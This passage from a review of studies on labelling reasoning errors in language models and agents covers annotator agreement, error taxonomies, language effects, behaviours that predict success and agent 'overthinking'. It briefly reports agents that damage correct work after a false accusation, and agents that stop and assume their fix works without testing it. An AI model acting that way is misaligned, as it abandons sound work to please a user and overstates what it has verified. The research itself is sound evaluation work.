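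The annotators had also recorded whether each response explicitly used logical expressions, appealed to everyday meaning or expressed uncertainty. Ozeki and colleagues used a fixed rule to rebuild the style labels from these simpler answers. Kappa rose to 0.48 for the thinking model but only to 0.19 for the other. Nobody had reread the responses, so the gain came from combining the existing observations consistently. These figures are rough, with 34 responses per model, but the method could also help with error types. Annotators could record separately whether a step contains a false fact, a miscalculation or an invalid inference, and a rule could then be used to determine the main type.

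### Why faults are harder to label

An annotator can often recognise that a model is checking its work from phrases such as "let me verify", without knowing whether the check is correct. Deciding whether a step is wrong takes more knowledge and attention, because the annotator has to solve part of the problem, and the models under study now work on problems that few people can solve.

Annotators also have more chances to disagree when they look for the first error than when they label the function of a given step from a list. They have to examine every step, and missing an early mistake moves the label to a later one. Two annotators who would agree about any single step can therefore choose different first errors if they overlook different mistakes.

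*LongRCA Bench* (2026) reports a similar problem with records of agents carrying out long tasks. Pairs of annotators chose the same step as the root cause of a failure in only 40.3% of cases. In the physics pilot, many of the mismatches were between neighbouring steps, but here the two choices were within five steps of each other in only 31 of 185 mismatches, so the annotators had mostly chosen quite different causes.

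The text may also lack the information an annotator needs. *ARBOR* (2026) describes a method for locating reasoning failures in long traces, including abandoned lines of reasoning. Four annotators confirmed 110 of the 176 flagged failures on which they reached a decision. They could not decide from the text on about an eighth of the suspected abandonments they reviewed. If they had been forced to choose, some of their labels would have been guesses.

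Annotators sometimes agree more easily on the type of a fault once it has been found. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, annotators gave the same reason for 82.0% of the 910 steps that both had called unsound (alpha 0.754). *AudioProcessBench* (2026) reports over 85% agreement on error types and over 95% on the position of errors, but its sample includes only traces on which two model annotators had already largely agreed. Both papers' figures leave out many of the hardest cases, so they are probably higher than agreement on a random set of traces would be.

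Discarding disputed items makes a benchmark's remaining labels more trustworthy, but a judge's score on them does not show how well the judge would do on the disputed traces. For *LSR-Ben*, three annotators marked the first wrong step and its type, and the researchers dropped about 15% of the items because the annotators reached no majority. ProcessBench dropped about 30%.

### What a sound study should report

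*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of agents that damage correct work after a false accusation, sets out a useful protocol for checking an automatic judge against human experts. The researchers fix the definitions before they draw a sample of 60 records, which covers every outcome and score level. Two experts label each record independently, without seeing which agent produced it or how the judge labelled it, and quote the passage that supports each label. The researchers then compare the judge's labels with those the experts settle on.

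A study of reasoning errors should also report the following:

- Agreement between people, separately from agreement between people and the model judge. A judge can match one annotator well on a label that a second annotator would dispute.
- Separate figures for whether there is an error, where it is and what type it is. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports an average agreement of 90.7% among three people labelling errors in puzzle solutions, but that figure alone does not show which of these decisions they found difficult.
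- The full counts behind any kappa, alpha or AC1, including how often the annotators agreed on the rarer label.
- The number of items that annotators disputed, could not decide or discarded, with agreement measured before anyone resolved the disputes.
- The score that chance would produce, especially if nearby steps count as matches. In the physics study, accepting a flag within one step of the first error raised the judges' score by 11.1 percentage points without the answer key, but flags placed at random would have gained 13.6.
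- Whether annotators and judges saw the final answer or the answer key, and how the judge does without the key. Results for flawed reasoning behind right answers should be separate, since comparing answers cannot reveal those errors.
- How much the labels change when the researchers reword the judge's prompt, and whether the judge does worse on long steps, late steps or particular kinds of step.

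## Whether the findings hold for other tasks and models

Even reliable labels describe only the traces that researchers labelled. Anyone who applies the results to a new task or model assumes that the same categories fit the new failures, that the errors occur in similar proportions, and that the same labels are associated with wrong answers.

Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. The category "calculation error" applies to both mathematics and code, but it accounted for 15% of the mathematics errors in DeltaBench and 48% of the failures that Abdollahi and colleagues found when models predicted a program's output. Neither figure measures how likely a trace with a calculation error is to end in a wrong answer. Measures of overthinking also vary by task. Guan and colleagues found that models lost over nine times as much accuracy on GPQA as on MATH500.

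### One list of errors for 35 datasets

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, tested most broadly whether one list can cover many tasks. ErrorMap is a method for building a list of error types from any collection of wrong answers. ErrorAtlas is the list it produced from 83 models and 35 datasets, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, medicine, tables, code and the use of software tools. The method has three stages, all run by gpt-oss-120b:

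1. The model reads a question and a wrong response, along with the reference answer and up to three correct responses by other models, if available. It lists what a correct answer needs, checks the response against each item, and writes a short label for the first major error.
2. It sorts a batch of these labels into categories, revises the categories as more batches arrive, and checks the final list for overlaps.
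3. It assigns each label to one category. Repeating the last two stages within a category produces subcategories.

The researchers sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in all, and derived 17 categories from them. The table compares some of these categories across all the datasets and on three difficult tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Category | All 35 datasets | MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH |
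|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 8% |
| Misinterpreted specification | 11.5% | 6% |
| Logical reasoning | 9.1% | 35% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | 12% |
| Computation | 8.5% | 22% |
| Output formatting | 7.7% | Under 1% |

The categories fit other tasks and models well. "Missing required element" appeared in 31 of the 35 datasets and in 82 of the 83 models. In one example, a model had to find all positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* such that *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ = 2001. It found 10, 10 and 1 and wrote out all three orderings, but its final answer gave only one of them.

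The proportions did not hold on the three difficult tests, where logical errors were nearly four times as common as across all the datasets. The figures for all datasets are probably averages over datasets or models, because the three tests alone contain 947 logical errors, or 13% of the sample. That would also explain why logical errors rank first in the paper's main list, while missing elements rank first in its table of percentages.

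Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that about 44% of the errors on the three tests had little to do with reasoning. Half of these were computation errors, which most of the lists described earlier count as reasoning errors.

The researchers tested the stability of their method in several ways. Over 95% of the failures fitted one of the 17 categories. When a second model was given the assigned category and a random alternative, it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This is an easy test, since guessing would score 50% and a random alternative is often clearly wrong. Choosing between similar categories, such as "logical reasoning" and "incomplete reasoning", would be harder. The researchers also rebuilt the list of categories twice, once with a larger sample and a reworded prompt, and once with a smaller sample and a smaller model. They judged by hand that the main categories stayed much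 the same.

Individual labels were less stable. When the researchers reworded the prompt for the first stage and compared 100 pairs of labels for the same failures, the labels named different errors in 25 pairs. A list of types can therefore stay the same when the prompt changes, even if many failures are assigned to a different type.

ErrorMap also analyzes the responses models give to users, and many of the 83 models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are not thinking models. The results support using one list of error types for many kinds of wrong answers, but they provide little evidence about long reasoning traces, where the first major error may be one the model later corrected.

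### The same problems in other languages

Comparisons between datasets involve different problems, but *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) kept the problems the same and changed the language of the reasoning. The researchers translated AIME problems into nine languages, including Chinese, French, Telugu and Swahili. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B read each translated problem and reasoned in either English or the language of the translation.

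Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted a sample of 100 wrong answers for each language and setting into five categories. Native speakers checked 20 labels in each of four languages and mostly agreed with them. The paper gives exact overall shares for only three of the categories.

| Main error | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in the problem's language |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (an invalid step or plan) | 47.6% | 34.4% |
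| Conceptual (a missing or misused fact or rule) | 21.4% | 24.9% |
| Output generation (wrong format or endless repetition) | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| Misreading the problem, or calculation | 30.3% | 29.4% |

Reasoning errors made up a smaller share of the model's failures outside English only because other errors increased more. Its average accuracy was 52.6% when it reasoned in English and 24.2% in the other languages. Some of the lost accuracy came from responses that drifted into the wrong language, which the researchers marked as wrong and left out of the error analysis. Without those responses, about 47% of attempts failed in English and 72% in the other languages. Reasoning errors therefore caused roughly 23 of every 100 attempts to fail in English and 25 of every 100 in the other languages.

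The results for single languages are less certain. In Telugu, conceptual errors rose from 14% to 28% of wrong answers when the model stopped reasoning in English. With nine languages and five categories, a few differences this large could arise by chance.

The shift may also be specific to long reasoning. On MMLU-ProX, a test of general knowledge that needs much shorter traces, models in the same family did about as well when reasoning in several other languages as in English. The 32-billion-parameter model did better in Chinese and French than in English. The researchers did not classify errors on that test.

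### Whether common behaviours predict right answers

A label can keep its meaning in new data and still be useless as a warning. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, asked whether the behaviours that distinguish thinking models also distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on six tests of text and image reasoning. GPT-4o marked whether each trace showed nine behaviours, such as planning or self-correction. For each behaviour *b*, they calculated:

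Behavioral Lift(*b*) = P(correct | *b* present) − P(correct | *b* absent)

If answers are right 70% of the time when a model corrects itself and 60% when it does not, the lift of self-correction is 10 percentage points. A question's difficulty may affect both the model's behaviour and its accuracy, so the researchers also had Qwen3-4B answer 250 mathematics problems eight times each and compared attempts at the same problem. The table gives the overall lift on text tests and the lift within problems for the thinking version of Qwen3-4B.

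| Behaviour | Frequency in thinking models | Frequency in other models | Overall lift, in points | Lift within problems, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Testing alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| Confidence that fits the reasoning | 66.1% (MATH-500) | 67.9% (MATH-500) | +79.6 | +30.5 |

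Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that no behaviour is both much more common in thinking models and strongly predictive of success. The overall lift supports this more strongly than the comparison within problems, where self-correction predicts success almost as well as fitting confidence does. The overall lift probably understates the value of self-correction because models correct themselves more often on hard problems, where they also fail more often. Difficulty could also explain why expressions of uncertainty seem harmful overall but make no difference within problems.

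The figures for confidence are probably too high, because the judge, GPT-4o, saw the correct answer. A judge that knows an answer is wrong can easily call a confident trace overconfident. The researchers point out that GPT-4o rarely found fitting confidence in lucky guesses (3.4% on text tests), so the label seems to depend on more than whether the final answer is correct. But GPT-4o also had the answer key when it decided which answers were lucky guesses. Comparing attempts at the same problem does not remove this bias.

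They also define a recovery rate, the share of traces with at least one detected failure that still end in a right answer. On MATH-500, it was 40.8% for thinking models and 17.8% for the others. On LogiQA2, a test of logical arguments, thinking models had the lower rate, at 11.1% compared with 24.5%. A trace can count as recovered even if the model repaired nothing, because the list of failures includes lucky guesses, which are right by definition.

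The ranking of behaviours was similar across the six tests and in the visible responses of seven leading models on GPQA-Diamond. The size of the lift varied more. Among the vision models, the lift of self-correction fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion, so a monitor tuned on small models could give self-correction too much weight in a larger one.

### When a step is an action

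An agent is a model that can act, for example by running commands or editing files, and then see the results. A step in its record may be a sentence or an action, so agents can fail in ways that a list of errors made for mathematics would miss, such as choosing the wrong tool or ignoring an error message. Repetition is also harder to judge, because while recalculating 33 + 50 never changes the sum, running a command again may be sensible if the agent is waiting for a download to finish.

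In *AlphaDiana*, published in October 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues combined three open-weight models (Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B-IT and Kimi-K2.6) with three agent programs (OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and OpenCode). Such a program, often called a harness, controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and when it must stop. Each model also answered the questions without a harness.

GPT-5.6-sol then labelled 2,857 wrong attempts from a set of 17 error labels, with several allowed per attempt. It marked a reasoning error in 83.2% of the attempts, repetitive cycles in 67.1% and a faulty check in 57.5%. A repetitive cycle meant doing substantially the same thing at least twice without new evidence, changed inputs or progress. Justified retries and independent checks did not count.

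The table shows how often wrong attempts contained repetition on HLE-Verifiable, a set of difficult questions with checkable answers.

| Model | With OpenCode | With ZeroClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 19.0% (15 of 79) | 33.3% (31 of 93) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 16.2% (12 of 74) | 24.4% (19 of 78) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66.0% (66 of 100) | 76.6% (36 of 47) |
| All three combined | 36.8% (93 of 253) | 39.4% (86 of 218) |

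Each model repeated itself less with the OpenCode harness than with ZeroClaw, by 8 to 14 percentage points. The gap between the combined rates is small because Qwen, which repeats itself most, made 40% of the wrong attempts with OpenCode and only 22% of those with ZeroClaw. If each model had equal weight, the rates would be 33.7% for OpenCode and 44.8% for ZeroClaw.

This comparison covers only wrong attempts, and the two harnesses may have failed on different questions, so some of the gap may come from the questions rather than the harness. The difference between models is also larger than the difference between harnesses. Still, an error rate for "Qwen3.5-27B" is incomplete without the name of the harness that ran the model.

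Repetition was also a poor predictor of whether an agent would run out of tokens, time or steps. On the same questions, 13.0% of OpenCode's wrong attempts hit one of these limits, while none of ZeroClaw's did, even though ZeroClaw's attempts were more repetitive.

When a study pools steps from all attempts, one very long record can also distort the figures. Among 75 wrong attempts by Gemma with ZeroClaw, 61.0% of all steps were tool use, but all of those tool steps came from a single attempt. Averaging the attempts' individual shares instead gives 1.3%.

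The labels are only moderately reliable. Two people labelled 42 of the records and agreed on 86.8% of decisions, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.47 because most labels were absent from most records. GPT-5.6-sol agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

### A different meaning of overthinking

Agents have also led researchers to use "overthinking" in a new sense. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, define it as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. They gave 19 models real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified and analysed 4,018 records of the attempts, according to the abstract (the results section gives 3,908). They describe three patterns:

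- **Analysis paralysis:** the agent keeps planning and makes little progress.
- **Rogue actions:** after an error, it issues several dependent actions at once, without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- **Premature disengagement:** it stops because it predicts that its solution works, or that the task is hopeless, without checking.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each record for overthinking from 0 to 10 without being told whether the bug was fixed. Thinking models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. Models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs, but smaller models also tended to score higher, so lack of ability could explain part of the link between overthinking and failure.

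Counting the tokens after a correct answer measures something different from overthinking as Cuadron and colleagues define it. Suppose one agent fixes a bug, runs the tests, sees them pass and then writes 5,000 tokens about why the fix works. A second agent makes a wrong edit, writes two sentences about why it must be right, and stops without running the tests. A token measure would count only the first agent as overthinking, because the second never had a correct solution. Under Cuadron and colleagues' definition, the second agent is a clear case of premature disengagement, a form of overthinking, and the first would probably score low because it checked its work against the environment.

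Their results for o1 also separate the two concepts, since more reasoning went with less overthinking in their sense. The average overthinking score was 2.77 with low reasoning effort, which uses fewer reasoning tokens, and 2.43 with high effort. The paper describes this as a 35% difference, but its averages give 14%. OpenAI hides o1's reasoning trace, so the judge had to rely mainly on the model's actions.

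The overthinking score, like repetition in *AlphaDiana*, depended on the software. When o1 could call tools through a built-in interface instead of writing its commands as text, its average score fell from 2.43 to 1.05, and the share of bugs it fixed rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. The researchers doubt that the interface alone explains such a large gain, because it helped o1 much less on another test.

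The overthinking score did predict success to some extent. A single low-effort attempt by o1 fixed 21.0% of the bugs. Making two attempts and keeping the one with the lower score raised this to 27.3%. This tests prediction better than a setup in which the judge has the answer key. However, the judge read the whole record and may have noticed failed tests or poor edits as well as overthinking. To show that overthinking itself was what helped, the researchers would have to compare this method with asking the same judge which attempt looked better.

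### What is known about the strongest models

Most researchers can't see the raw reasoning traces of the strongest closed models, but they can still classify wrong answers or compare scores on separate skills, as two studies of visual questions did in late 2026.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 tasks of intuitive visual reasoning. Errors in perception caused 53% of the failures, mistakes about things the image only implies, such as a person's intentions, caused 41%, and errors in abstract reasoning caused 5%. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. Models from different developers therefore often fail a given task for the same reason, though the mix of errors varies by task.

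These percentages depend heavily on the choice of questions. A test of hard-to-read images will produce many perception errors, while the AIME problems in the language study could not produce any, because the model received them as text. The results don't show that logical errors have become rare in long proofs or programs.

The best models also differ in their weaknesses. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities, but Qwen-3.8-Max was better at recognising colours and abstract concepts. The model with the best overall score can still be a poor choice for a task that depends on one of its weaker abilities.

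### Findings that rest on older models

Several of the most detailed results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. The newer studies measured other things, so they do not show whether these results hold for current models.

| Finding | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Mix of errors by subject (DeltaBench) | QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
| Causes of failure in predicting a program's output (Abdollahi and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 |
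| Missing and unnecessary hops (Yadav and colleagues) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained on its output |
| Change in errors between languages | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
| Overthinking as neglect of feedback (Cuadron and colleagues) | 19 models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1 |

Lee and colleagues published their analysis of unused errors in June 2026, and Guan and colleagues published their measurements of lost accuracy in October 2026, but both used models from 2025 or earlier. Their categories probably still apply to current models, but the percentages may have changed considerably. One way to check would be to annotate 200 traces from a current open-weight model, which would cost about $3,000 at DeltaBench's original rate of about $15 per trace.
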